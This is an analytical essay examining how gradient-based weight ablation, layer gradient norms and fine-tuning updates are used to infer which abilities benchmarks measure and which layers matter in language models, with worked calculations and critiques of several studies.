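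OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-choice questions for each ability, guided by sample questions. The sample question for factual knowledge asks for the capital of Australia. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one ability's questions solely to collect gradients, then discarded the fine-tuned version. They scored each feed-forward weight by multiplying its gradient by its value, which gives a first-order estimate of how zeroing it would change the loss. Then, in the original model, they zeroed the 1.024 per cent of feed-forward weights with the highest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, that is about 58 million weights.

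The researchers did this for every ability, which produced ten damaged models, and ran them on ten benchmarks. They tried shares from 0.001 to 4.096 per cent and chose 1.024 per cent, which they describe as the smallest that had a clear effect specific to each ability. They don't print the results of those trials.

The researchers left the attention weights intact because zeroing them did far more harm. The undamaged Llama solved 77.3 per cent of GSM8K problems. It solved 74.2 per cent with the top feed-forward weights for quantitative reasoning zeroed, but only 9.0 per cent when the top 1.024 per cent were chosen from all the weights, including attention. One problem asks how long a woman walks in five eight-hour working days if she walks for 5 minutes every hour. The original model correctly answered 200 minutes. A model with damaged feed-forward weights wrote fluent steps but multiplied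 by an extra 60 and answered 12,000. With attention damaged as well, the model repeated sums in a loop.

Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, checked a sample of the questions. Each saw 50, five per ability, and chose the ability that fitted best from the list. Their choices matched the intended ability in 92.2 per cent of cases, ranging from 74 to 100 per cent across the abilities. The format of the questions probably helped them, since only the analogy questions ask for the missing word in a pair. The model's gradients could depend on format too.

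The volunteers judged which ability a question tested, not whether its marked answer was right. In the sample question for relationships, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, but the marked answer is that Alice is Charlie's grandmother, which doesn't follow. If o4-mini copied this kind of mistake, some of the largest gradients for this ability would come from questions where the model is right and the marked answer is wrong.

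### The Ability Impact Score

To compare benchmarks with different formats, Kim and colleagues divide the accuracy lost by the accuracy the model had above chance. If P is the original model's accuracy on a benchmark, P_a its accuracy after they ablate ability a, and P_chance the accuracy of random guessing, then

Ability Impact Score = (P − P_a) / (P − P_chance).

A score of 1 means the ablated model does no better than guessing, and a negative score means the ablation raised accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.25 for four-choice questions and 0 for benchmarks where the model writes its own answer, such as GSM8K and NQ-Open (short-answer factual questions).

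Ablating quantitative reasoning took GSM8K from 0.773 to 0.7422 and NQ-Open from 0.1789 to 0.1357:

GSM8K: (0.773 − 0.7422) / 0.773 = 0.04

NQ-Open: (0.1789 − 0.1357) / 0.1789 = 0.24

By this measure, removing "quantitative reasoning" hurts NQ-Open, a factual benchmark, six times as much as a mathematics one. The two benchmarks may have something in common, for instance because many factual questions ask for dates and amounts. Alternatively, the ablation may have done general damage, which affected NQ-Open more because the model's knowledge of its answers was weaker to begin with.

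Ablating contextual recall had a similar effect, with scores of 0.05 for GSM8K and 0.33 for NQ-Open. This suggests that ablation damages the model generally, because removing two supposedly different abilities produced the same imbalance. The model lost 3.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.3 on NQ-Open. Most of the gap between the scores arises because the formula divides each loss by the model's starting accuracy, which was much lower on NQ-Open.

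The exact values need some caution. In their full table of scores, Kim and colleagues report 0.0598 for quantitative reasoning on GSM8K and 0.0696 on NQ-Open, although the model and the share of ablated weights are the same. They don't explain the difference. NQ-Open is still slightly higher. The figures below come from the full table, the only one that covers all ten benchmarks.

### The four findings

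| Benchmark | Form of answer | Average of the ten scores | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | program | 0.193 | 0.047 to 0.328 |
| MBPP | program | 0.113 | 0.092 to 0.132 |
| NQ-Open | short text | 0.070 | 0.019 to 0.094 |
| GSM8K | worked solution | 0.068 | 0.044 to 0.091 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | choice | 0.045 | 0.011 to 0.069 |
| CommonsenseQA | choice | 0.042 | 0.026 to 0.064 |
| HellaSwag | choice | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.041 |
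| ARC-Challenge | choice | 0.021 | 0.008 to 0.040 |
| WinoGrande | choice | 0.014 | −0.002 to 0.034 |
| LogiQA | choice | 0.013 | −0.010 to 0.033 |

Kim and colleagues mainly find that every benchmark draws on several abilities. On GSM8K, factual knowledge and semantic relationships score highest, and quantitative reasoning scores only moderately. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, commonsense and temporal reasoning score highest. But every benchmark would also seem to need every ability if each ablation made the model slightly worse at everything. Such general damage would produce mostly positive scores, and 95 of the 100 scores are positive.

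They also report that benchmarks with similar labels need different abilities. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open both count as tests of knowledge, but inductive reasoning has the highest score on CommonsenseQA and the lowest on NQ-Open, where spatial and temporal reasoning score highest. They add that Llama gets 77.1 per cent on CommonsenseQA and 17.9 per cent on NQ-Open. This gap is poor evidence of different abilities, because the model picks one of five options on CommonsenseQA but has to produce the expected wording itself on NQ-Open.

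The coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, have the highest scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that writing programs takes a broad set of skills, so narrow fine-tuning should help little, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that programs are long and one wrong token can break them. Suppose general damage to the model gives each token a 0.1 per cent chance of being a fatal error. A five-token answer then fails 0.5 per cent of the time and a 200-token program 18 per cent of the time. In the table, all four benchmarks where the model writes its answer have higher averages than all six where it chooses one. Length can't be the whole explanation, because answers on NQ-Open are short, although the model starts from a much lower accuracy there.

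MBPP's scores were almost the same whichever ability Kim and colleagues ablated. Across the full table, the choice of benchmark accounts for about 76 per cent of the variation in scores and the choice of ability for about 2 per cent. The remaining 22 per cent depends on the combination of the two, and only this part could show which abilities a particular benchmark needs. Most of that 22 per cent comes from HumanEval.

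Kim and colleagues also found that an ability can hurt performance. Ablating factual knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning gave slightly negative scores on LogiQA, as did ablating temporal reasoning or semantic relationships on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. They suggest that outside knowledge leads the model towards plausible wrong answers on LogiQA, where the right answer follows from the premises alone.

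The effects are tiny, and smaller than the 1 to 2 percentage points that Kim and colleagues report. The most negative score in their table for LogiQA is −0.0098. A model with perfect accuracy would be 75 points above chance on that benchmark, so the gain can be at most 0.7 points. The same calculation for WinoGrande gives less than 0.1. The negative scores could easily be noise. If an ablation flips 60 answers in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the net change has a standard deviation of about eight questions, or 0.8 points.

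### Specific loss or general damage?

If the weights zeroed for an ability really serve that ability, a benchmark's score should usually drop most when the weights for its most obvious ability are zeroed. The table shows how that ability ranks among the ten in six cases where the most obvious ability seems fairly clear.

| Benchmark | Most obvious ability | Score | Rank among the ten | Highest-scoring ability |
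|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2 | quantitative reasoning |
| NQ-Open | factual knowledge | 0.086 | 4 | spatial reasoning |
| HellaSwag | commonsense reasoning | 0.034 | 4 (tied) | inductive reasoning |
| LogiQA | deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5 | commonsense and temporal reasoning |
| GSM8K | quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 6 (tied) | factual knowledge |
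| CommonsenseQA | commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | 9 (tied) | inductive reasoning |

With ties split evenly, the average rank is 5.25, close to the 5.5 expected from random rankings. Kim and colleagues would take this as evidence that benchmark labels are misleading, which may be true for some benchmarks. It is harder to believe that CommonsenseQA needs commonsense reasoning less than almost anything else on the list. The obvious alternative is that the ablation didn't remove commonsense reasoning, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores which explanation is right.

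Researchers could use the diagnostic questions to check whether each ability is named correctly, by ablating the abilities one at a time and testing the model on fresh questions for all ten. If the ablations are specific, each should do the most harm to its own ability. If ablating commonsense reasoning hurts performance on arithmetic questions as much as on commonsense ones, the name is wrong, and so is any conclusion about which benchmarks need commonsense. Kim and colleagues don't report this test in the paper or its appendices.

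It would also help to know how much the ten sets of weights overlap. Two random sets of this size would share about 1 per cent of their members. The real sets probably share more, because the score multiplies the gradient by the weight, and the original weights are the same for all ten abilities. A weight of 0.5 reaches the same score as a weight of 0.05 with a gradient only a tenth as large, so large weights have an advantage on every dataset. Kim and colleagues expect mild overlap, since human abilities overlap too, and write that they found distinct clusters of weights using the gradients, but the paper gives no figures for the overlap.

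The shared format is another likely source of overlap. All ten datasets consist of four-choice questions, so part of each gradient must come from learning to pick an option, whatever the question is about. To measure that part, researchers could add an eleventh dataset of four-choice questions that need no real ability, for instance because the prompt states which option is right. They could then zero only the weights that rank high for an ability but not for this dataset.

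Kim and colleagues also don't report an ablation of randomly chosen weights. That control would be useful but probably too easy to pass, since a set of weights could pass it just by including some that the model needs for language in general. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, found such a region, containing about 1 per cent of a model's parameters. Changing even a single parameter in certain dimensions could destroy the model's command of language. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024), removing the top-ranked dimensions severely harmed LLaMA-2 models, but removing middle-ranked, bottom-ranked or random ones had no noticeable effect.

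Zeroing random weights can therefore do little harm even when the selected weights serve language as a whole. If a gradient score picks out such weights, zeroing them will do much more damage than the random control, even though the damage has nothing to do with quantitative reasoning. A stricter control would zero the weights that score highest on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia passages, and check whether the benchmark profile differs.

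Damage unrelated to any ability can also look selective. The website OpenTrain quotes a study that shrank the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, choosing what to remove only by the size of the weights. Performance fell on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It rose by 46 to 75 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and multi-step reasoning held up on another benchmark. The drop on GSM8K would have seemed to support a researcher who had called the removed weights "mathematical". The rise on IFEval also shows that damage can improve a score without removing an ability that interferes with the task, and by far more than the negative values on LogiQA.

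Kim and colleagues report one value for each combination, with no repeated runs. Repeating the procedure would show which differences are stable. One could split an ability's 2,000 questions into two halves, rank the weights separately from each, and produce two damaged models. If their profiles differ from each other as much as from the profiles of other abilities, the ability labels add no information. This is a real possibility because many of the differences are small. For example, ablating contextual recall lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.7 points more than ablating quantitative reasoning did.

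### What zeroing adds to the damage

Even a perfectly specific set of weights could get a misleading score, because zeroing a component both removes its information about the prompt and puts false information in its place. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion shows how much the model needs the component. Spoofing makes the rest of the model treat the prompt as a different one, or gives it a combination of signals that it never received in training.

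Suppose a component outputs 11 when the right answer is "yes" and 9 when it is "no". The rest of the model subtracts 10 and uses the result, 1 or −1, as the score for "yes" relative to "no". The right answer gets a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Zeroing the component changes the score to −10 for every question, so the model gives "no" a probability of almost 1. If half the answers are "yes", the average loss is 5.0. Replacing the output with its average, 10, gives a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Both replacements delete the same information, so the extra loss of 4.3 from zeroing comes from spoofing.

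The second replacement, mean ablation, uses the component's average output. This avoids the worst of the problem, but the average can also be a value that the component never produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random. That value is realistic, but it may come from a prompt with a different answer. Counterfactual ablation uses the output from a version of the same prompt without the relevant information, for example with the names replaced by unrelated ones. This usually keeps the signals consistent, but someone has to design the altered prompts for every task, which would be difficult for a benchmark as varied as NQ-Open.

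Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search for the least harmful constant, measures harm against the original model's predictions. It replaces the component's output A(x) on prompt x with

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when a replaces A(x) on every prompt.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can give a lower loss than the constant a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can beat it. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average loss over random constants can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any loss these methods add beyond that of a* therefore comes from spoofing.

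The choice of ablation method affects which parts seem important as well as how important they seem. Li and Janson tested this on a task where GPT-2-small has to supply the right name. For each method, they ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks by the loss caused by ablating them, then compared the ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

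These methods replace the output of a component, while Kim and colleagues zeroed individual weights, so the figures don't apply directly, but the same problem can arise. A weight multiplies an incoming signal and adds the result to a neuron's input. If the weight is 0.5 and the signal varies between 3 and 5, the contribution varies between 1.5 and 2.5. Zeroing the weight removes this variation, which carries information, but also lowers the neuron's input by 2 on average. With 58 million weights zeroed, such shifts could add up and push many neurons outside their usual range.

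The natural equivalent of mean ablation would zero the weights and add their average lost contribution back to each neuron. If the Ability Impact Scores fell sharply after this correction, much of the original performance loss came from removing those averages. Tuning the added constants, as in optimal ablation, would reduce the performance loss further, but there are so many constants that tuning them could start to retrain the model instead of just making the ablation fairer.

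Gradient-times-weight scores also omit the sign of the product, so the zeroed weights include some whose removal should, to first order, improve the model's answers to the diagnostic questions. An ablation meant to remove an ability may therefore partly strengthen it. An easy variation would be to zero only the weights whose removal should raise the loss.

### Do different models have the same profile?

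Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. If three models trained by different companies had the same profiles, this would suggest that the profiles describe the benchmarks. For each benchmark, they stretched a model's ten scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, and compared pairs of models with a measure called Jensen-Shannon similarity. It treats each profile as a set of shares that add up to 1. For profiles p and q with average m = (p + q)/2,

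similarity = 1 − ½ [Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i)].

Identical profiles score 1, and profiles with no ability in common score 0. The pairs of models scored between 0.53 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Because every value is above 0.5, Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have broadly consistent profiles.

But unrelated profiles would be expected to score above 0.5. A benchmark that needs only one ability has a similarity of 0.69 to one that needs that ability and another in equal parts. To roughly estimate the chance level for ten abilities, we can make up unrelated profiles by giving one random ability a 0, another a 1, and the other eight random values in between. Their expected similarity is about 0.78, higher than the models' mean of 0.64.

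This doesn't prove that the models disagree more than they would by chance. Real profiles may have a few peaks and many low values, and unrelated profiles of that shape would have a lower similarity. Some software also returns the square root of the divergence, and if the published values were computed that way, the random profiles would score only about 0.53. A better baseline would shuffle the names of the abilities within the real profiles many times and recompute the similarity, but the paper gives the full scores only for Llama.

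Kim and colleagues use CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open as an example of two benchmarks that need different abilities. By the formula above, the two benchmarks' profiles in Llama have a similarity of 0.75. The same measure can't show both that these benchmarks are very different and that models with an average similarity of 0.64 are much alike.

Stretching the scores makes the comparison more sensitive to noise. On HellaSwag, Llama's ten scores all lie between 0.024 and 0.041, but the stretched profile runs from 0 to 1. If those small differences are noise, the stretched profile is mostly noise too, and two models could look different on a benchmark that affects them in the same way.

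Researchers can also study what benchmarks measure without using gradients or damaging a model. According to a Plushcap summary of a Hugging Face post, BenchMIRT does this by analysing models' answers to individual questions. In this analysis, BBQ, a test of social bias, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, aligned more strongly with reasoning than their stated purposes suggest. BenchMIRT also predicted unseen answers with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for a prediction from benchmark averages. Models' answers could also be used to test Benchmark Profiling. If GSM8K depends more on factual knowledge than on quantitative reasoning, models that differ mainly in factual knowledge should differ more on GSM8K than models that differ mainly in arithmetic.

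## Does a layer's gradient reflect the task or the architecture?

A layer may have large gradients on a benchmark because of the benchmark's questions, or because its position in the network gives it large gradients on almost any data. In a transformer, position matters partly because residual connections give the gradient more paths from the loss to early layers than to late ones.

### Counting the routes

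Take a model with four layers. If x_l is the residual stream entering layer l, and F_l(x_l) is what the layer adds to it, then

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l).

Let g_l be the gradient of the loss with respect to x_l, and J_l the matrix of derivatives of F_l. By the chain rule,

g_l = g_(l+1) + J_lᵀg_(l+1).

The term g_(l+1) comes back unchanged along the residual connection, which is called the identity path, and the other term comes back through the layer. Starting from g_5, the gradient at the output of the last layer, repeated substitution gives

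g_4 = g_5 + J_4ᵀg_5

g_3 = g_5 + J_4ᵀg_5 + J_3ᵀg_4

g_2 = g_5 + J_4ᵀg_5 + J_3ᵀg_4 + J_2ᵀg_3

g_1 = g_5 + J_4ᵀg_5 + J_3ᵀg_4 + J_2ᵀg_3 + J_1ᵀg_2.

The gradient has five terms at the input of layer 1, and four, three and two at the inputs of layers 2, 3 and 4. A layer's weights get their gradient from the stream at the layer's output, where there is one term fewer, but the number of terms still falls by one with each layer.

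Ahmad, Cao and Yun (*CascadeFormer*, 2026) call the number of terms at a layer's input its gradient fan-in. They propose it as one reason the last layers of deep transformers often contribute little. In their account, early layers learn from a rich mixture of signals, while late layers learn from a simpler, less informative signal.

A sum with more terms can still be smaller, because terms can cancel. Suppose the stream is a single number and g_5 is 1. If every J is 0.1, g_1 is 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, and if every J is −0.1, g_1 is about 0.66. In a real model the stream has thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so adding terms usually makes the sum longer. This tends to make gradients larger in the early layers, though the terms can still partly cancel.

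The count also depends on how we group the terms. If we multiply everything out, 16 paths lead from g_5 to the input of layer 1, and 8, 4 and 2 lead to the inputs of the next three layers. The fan-in would then halve with each layer instead of falling by one. Ahmad and colleagues grouped the terms to count distinct signals rather than every combination of layers.

### Gradients and importance in pretraining

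Ahmad and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so their results concern pretraining, not fine-tuning. Their main model was a 16-layer transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens of text. They computed the norm of each layer's gradient at every step, added up the norms over training, and divided each layer's total by the sum for all layers. This share fell roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last, as the fan-in does.

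A layer's functional importance was measured by how much perplexity rose when the layer was bypassed and its residual connection left in place. Layers with a larger gradient share tended to be more important, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.62. In ResNet-50, an image network, the correlation was 0.83.

Ahmad and colleagues also trained a transformer with an extra loss attached to each layer. In a four-layer model, this would change the fan-in from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 11, 7, 4 and 2. In the 16-layer model, the gradients did fall more steeply with depth. The training text was the same, so the data did not cause the change. The correlation with importance was 0.99, which they treat as a consistency check because the extra losses train the early layers directly.

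The correlation of 0.62 may reflect the order of the layers more than their gradients. According to Ahmad and colleagues, ranking layers by their share of the gradient gives the same order as ranking them by fan-in, which in a plain transformer is the order of the layers. If the match is exact, ranking layers by gradient is the same as numbering them from first to last, and the correlation only means that earlier layers tend to matter more. Testing whether gradients add information beyond layer order would require comparing layers at similar depths, or the same layer in several models.

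Accumulated gradients did work well for pruning. The model's perplexity was 17.9 before pruning. The table shows its perplexity after Ahmad and colleagues removed the layers ranked lowest by each of three measures.

| Layers removed | Accumulated gradient norm | Similarity of neighbouring layers' representations | Gradient-times-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 28.5 | 127.7 |
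| 4 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 4,715 |

With four layers removed, accumulated gradients and similarity gave identical results, so both methods presumably selected the same layers. The gradient-times-weight score, computed on a small sample after training, did far worse, and its results with four layers removed varied very widely between runs.

This difference disappeared on the HellaSwag benchmark. With four layers removed, the model pruned by gradient-times-weight scores got 33.6 per cent of questions right, and the one pruned by accumulated gradients got 33.4 per cent (guessing would give 25). A layer that matters a lot for predicting ordinary text may therefore matter much less for a particular benchmark, and gradients recorded in pretraining come from predicting ordinary text.

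### Changing the size or the routes

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether late layers contribute little because their gradients are small. At every training step, they scaled each layer's gradient so that all the norms equalled the largest one. If small gradients were the cause, this should have made the late layers more important, but they contributed even less than in the ordinary model.

This test is weaker than it looks because the models were trained with AdamW, which adjusts for gradient size. If a layer's gradients were ten times as large throughout training, AdamW would take almost the same steps. The multiplier varied from step to step, so the rescaling must have had some effect, but it probably changed the late layers' updates much less than their gradients. The experiment is good evidence that a large gradient doesn't make a layer important, but it doesn't show what would happen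 if the late layers changed faster.

In a companion experiment, Ahmad and colleagues added routes instead. They ran the last four layers of an eight-layer model two, three, three and five times in a row, reusing the same weights each time. Summed over all the repeats, the fan-in of these layers rose from 5, 4, 3 and 2 to 27, 33, 24 and 20. Their gradients grew larger than those of the early layers, and their importance rose.

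Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the structure of the gradient, rather than its size, limits what late layers learn. However, repeating a layer also changes how the model computes its predictions. The last layer now performs five of the model's 17 steps instead of one of eight, so removing it should do more harm even if fan-in has no effect. A useful control would run the repeats as before but compute the weights' gradient from only one of them. If the layer still became more important, the extra steps would be a likelier explanation than fan-in.

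Both experiments are consistent with the idea that gradient size can predict a layer's importance without causing it, but they don't establish that fan-in is the cause. Ahmad and colleagues also don't settle whether the pattern holds in models with over 100 billion parameters. They note that a late layer with small gradients in many different directions isn't necessarily redundant.

### Do layers keep their rank from task to task?

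If architecture largely determines a layer's gradients, the ranking of layers should hardly change when the same model trains on different tasks. Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues (2025), in *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning*, claim that the ranking stays largely the same across tasks and over the course of training. They wanted to fine-tune models on small devices, and a stable ranking would let developers choose in advance which layers to train.

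Quélennec and colleagues draw most of their evidence from three small image networks (MobileNetV2, MCUNet and ProxylessNAS). They fine-tuned each on seven image datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, and compared the layer rankings of every pair of runs. For MobileNetV2, the Spearman correlation between rankings was never below 0.8. They report the same pattern for the other two networks, for the image transformer SwinT, and for BERT and RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned on three language tasks. BERT and RoBERTa read a whole text at once and aren't built to generate text. The study didn't test any model that writes answers one token at a time, such as Llama or Qwen.

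Their measure also tends to keep the ranking of layers stable across tasks. It divides each channel's gradient norm by the memory needed to train that channel, then adds up the results for the layer. A channel here is one of a layer's inputs, together with the weights applied to it. The memory needed is the same for every task. Suppose two layers need 1 and 100 units of memory, and their gradient norms are 2 and 10 on one task and 10 and 2 on another. The raw ranking reverses between tasks, but dividing by memory gives 2 and 0.1 on the first task and 10 and 0.02 on the second, so the layer that needs less memory ranks first both times. Quélennec and colleagues acknowledge that the division strengthens the pattern.

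Layer rankings can also differ between tasks when their correlation is 0.8. If two tasks rank a model's ten layers identically except that the first and fifth trade places, the correlation is still 0.81, but the top layer is different for each task.

The claim about stability over time has less support. Quélennec and colleagues summed each layer's gradients over all the epochs of a run before comparing runs, so their correlations can't be used to tell whether the ranking changed during training. Tian and colleagues found that TinyLlama's layer 20 stood out consistently when they fine-tuned it on commonsense questions, but less so on arithmetic. They also found that the profile shifted during training. The two findings are compatible if most layers keep roughly the same rank and a few respond to the task.

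Quélennec and colleagues report that the gradients of channels within a layer do depend on the task, but they used a t-test to compare the average gradient across channels. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have different averages but the same ranking, so a difference in averages needn't mean that different channels matter. In the transformers, even runs on the same dataset with different seeds usually differed on this test. A rank correlation like the one they used for layers would have been more informative.

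If layer rankings are as stable as Quélennec and colleagues claim, we can learn little about a benchmark from the ranking computed on it. The layer with the largest gradients on history questions would probably also rank near the top for geography and arithmetic.

### Why two studies predict opposite profiles

Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LAARA*, predict the opposite of what fan-in suggests. According to one of their lemmas, the gradient's norm cannot grow between the last layer and the first, provided that βγ is at most 1. Here β is a limit on the slope of the activation function, and γ is a limit on how much a layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector. Each step back through a layer multiplies the norm by at most βγ, so if βγ is 0.9 in a 12-layer model, the norm at the first layer is at most 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent, of the norm at the last.

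The proof describes layers with a residual connection but leaves the connection out of the derivative. It takes g_l to be J_lᵀg_(l+1), whereas the full expression is g_(l+1) + J_lᵀg_(l+1). Restoring the missing term raises the upper limit on the factor by which each layer can multiply the gradient norm from βγ to 1 + βγ. If βγ is 0.9, that factor could be anything from 0.1 to 1.9, so the lemma's conditions allow the norm to grow or shrink towards the early layers. The disagreement with Ahmad and colleagues therefore comes from omitting the residual connection from the derivative.

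Yet Tripathi and colleagues did find that gradients increased with depth when they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a 12-layer model related to BERT, with LoRA on two language tasks. LoRA adds a matrix that is the product of two small ones, B and A. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between a layer's depth and its gradient norm was 0.97 for A and 0.69 for B.

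One possible reason is that DeBERTa, like BERT, normalizes the residual stream after adding each sublayer's output. Even the identity path then passes through a normalization at every sublayer, which changes the gradient on its way back. Ahmad and colleagues' account covers the more common design, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that each sublayer takes as input.

LoRA itself could also affect the pattern. By the chain rule, A's gradient is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by Bᵀ and a constant, and B starts at zero. Suppose two layers have equally large gradients for the full matrix, but the entries of B have grown to about 0.1 in the first layer and 0.01 in the second. A's gradient is then about ten times as large in the first layer. The size of A's gradient therefore partly reflects how much the adapter has already learned, so comparing it with gradients of the original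 weights is risky.

Fan-in doesn't reliably predict the profile in models of the more common design either. In the RoSA trial runs, for example, most of Mistral-7B's larger gradients were in the middle and upper layers. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, and pretraining may have given the layers different functions and differently scaled weights.

The image networks also show that simple bounds can mispredict gradients. In these networks, a residual connection can skip a group of several layers, but none skips the individual layers within the group. Quélennec and colleagues report that the first layer in such a group generally has a much larger gradient than the others, although the inequality they derive for this case gives it the smallest.

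### Choosing layers by gradient norm

Despite these problems, researchers have got good results by using gradients to choose which parts of a model to train. Tian and colleagues' layer-picking method also did well on commonsense questions. The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Layers picked at random | Layers picked by gradient norm | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
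| TinyLlama | 37.3 | 38.6 | 39.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.6 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 75.1 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

Training eight layers at a time instead of two also raised LLaMA2-7B's arithmetic score by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 3.0 points gained by selecting layers by gradient rather than at random.

Tripathi and colleagues use squared gradient norms to decide how large each layer's LoRA matrices should be. Llama-3.2-3B solved 27.2 per cent of GSM8K problems after training on mathematics with their method, compared with 24.5 per cent with standard LoRA. Their method also trained 17 per cent fewer parameters.

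These results make it reasonable to use gradient norms to choose which layers to train, since a method that can train only some layers benefits from picking those where the loss falls fastest. The choice doesn't require knowing what each layer stores, because the frozen layers still run on every question and supply whatever facts they hold. If a model stored all its knowledge of geography in the frozen layers and only needed to learn to answer with a single letter, training the other layers could still raise its score on a geography benchmark.

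A method can even work when the explanation for it is doubtful. Tripathi and colleagues argue that later layers need larger LoRA matrices because their updates have to cover more directions. But when they measured the effective rank of the updates in DeBERTa, it fell from about 6 in the first layer to about 2 in the last. Their method, which gave the later layers larger matrices, still beat standard LoRA on all eight language tasks they tried. The improvement could come from using smaller matrices in early layers that needed little training, or from changing the matrices' size during training.

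Quélennec and colleagues found that training the weights with the largest gradients can be unnecessary. Under their tightest memory limit, MobileNetV2 averaged 74.9 per cent on the seven image datasets when they picked new channels at random from the top-ranked layers every epoch. Always training the channels with the largest reweighted gradients gave 74.5 per cent, and picking channels at random from the whole network gave 74.2 per cent. They suggest that choosing only the channels with the largest gradients leaves many useful channels frozen for the entire run.

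The choice of channels mattered more for RoBERTa. Under the same limit, training the channels with the largest gradients gave an average score of 86.6 per cent on the three language tasks, compared with 80.1 per cent for random channels in the top-ranked layers. Almost all of this difference came from one task, on which the scores were 76.3 and 57.2 per cent. The best way to choose weights therefore varies between models and tasks. If a model can learn a task about equally well through different sets of channels, as MobileNetV2 did, success with one set doesn't show that the relevant knowledge was in that set.

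### Comparing the same layer on different data

To separate the task from the architecture, a researcher can keep the model and the layer the same and change only the data. Suppose two layers of one model have these gradient norms on three benchmarks (invented numbers):

| Benchmark | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 6 |
| Geography | 1 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1.5 |

Layer 20 has the larger gradient every time, so its high rank on history isn't evidence of anything historical. The history gradients are twice the geography gradients in both layers. That could happen if the model knew the history answers less well, and it doesn't single out either layer. Compared with arithmetic, however, history doubles the gradient in layer 5 and quadruples it in layer 20. Dividing one ratio by the other,

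(6 / 1.5) / (2 / 1) = 2,

so the change from arithmetic to history affects layer 20 twice as much as layer 5.

This calculation cancels any factor that multiplies a layer's gradient equally on every dataset, including the number of weights in the layer and the way pretraining divided the scale between matrices. The number of paths from the loss back to the layer is also the same for all three benchmarks, but the size of the gradient along each path can change with the text.

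Answer length and predictability can affect some layers more than others, so their effects don't cancel out. The researcher should match the history and arithmetic answers on length, predictability and format.

The researcher also needs to know how far from 1 the ratio could fall by chance. To estimate this, the researcher can split the history questions at random into two halves and repeat the calculation with the halves in place of the two benchmarks. If random halves often give ratios as far from 1 as 2 or ½, the difference between history and arithmetic could easily be noise. The researcher could then repeat the comparison with a different history benchmark to see whether the result depends on the subject or only on one collection of questions.

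## Do the weights that change most hold what the model learned?

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning shows what training changed, which gradients alone don't. The weights that moved furthest don't necessarily hold what the model learned. How far a weight moves also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number format, and undoing some of the largest changes can make a model more accurate.

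### From gradient to update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. If the gradient at step t is g_t, the averages are

m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages and η for the learning rate, the weight changes by

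update = −η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero.

If a weight has the same gradient g at every step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g². The size of each step is then η|g| / (|g| + ε), which is 0.99999999η when g is 1 and 0.99999η when g is 0.001. Weights with these two gradients move almost equally far, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first a thousand times as far as the second.

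Under Adam, how far a weight moves depends more on how steady its gradient is than on how large it is. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1 because successive batches push it in opposite directions. Adam's running average of that gradient soon settles near ±0.05, so the weight takes small steps back and forth. After 100 steps it is less than twice the learning rate from its starting point, while a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 has moved about 100 times the learning rate. Ranking the two by gradient size would put the weight that moved less first.

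AdamW, the variant that most of the studies here use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, 15,000 steps shrink a weight by about 0.3 per cent even if no training example affects it.

"Changed most" can also refer to either absolute or relative change. If training moves two weights of 0.5 and 0.005 by 0.001 each, the absolute changes are equal, but the relative changes are 0.2 per cent and 20 per cent. A ranking by relative change therefore favours weights that were close to zero before training.

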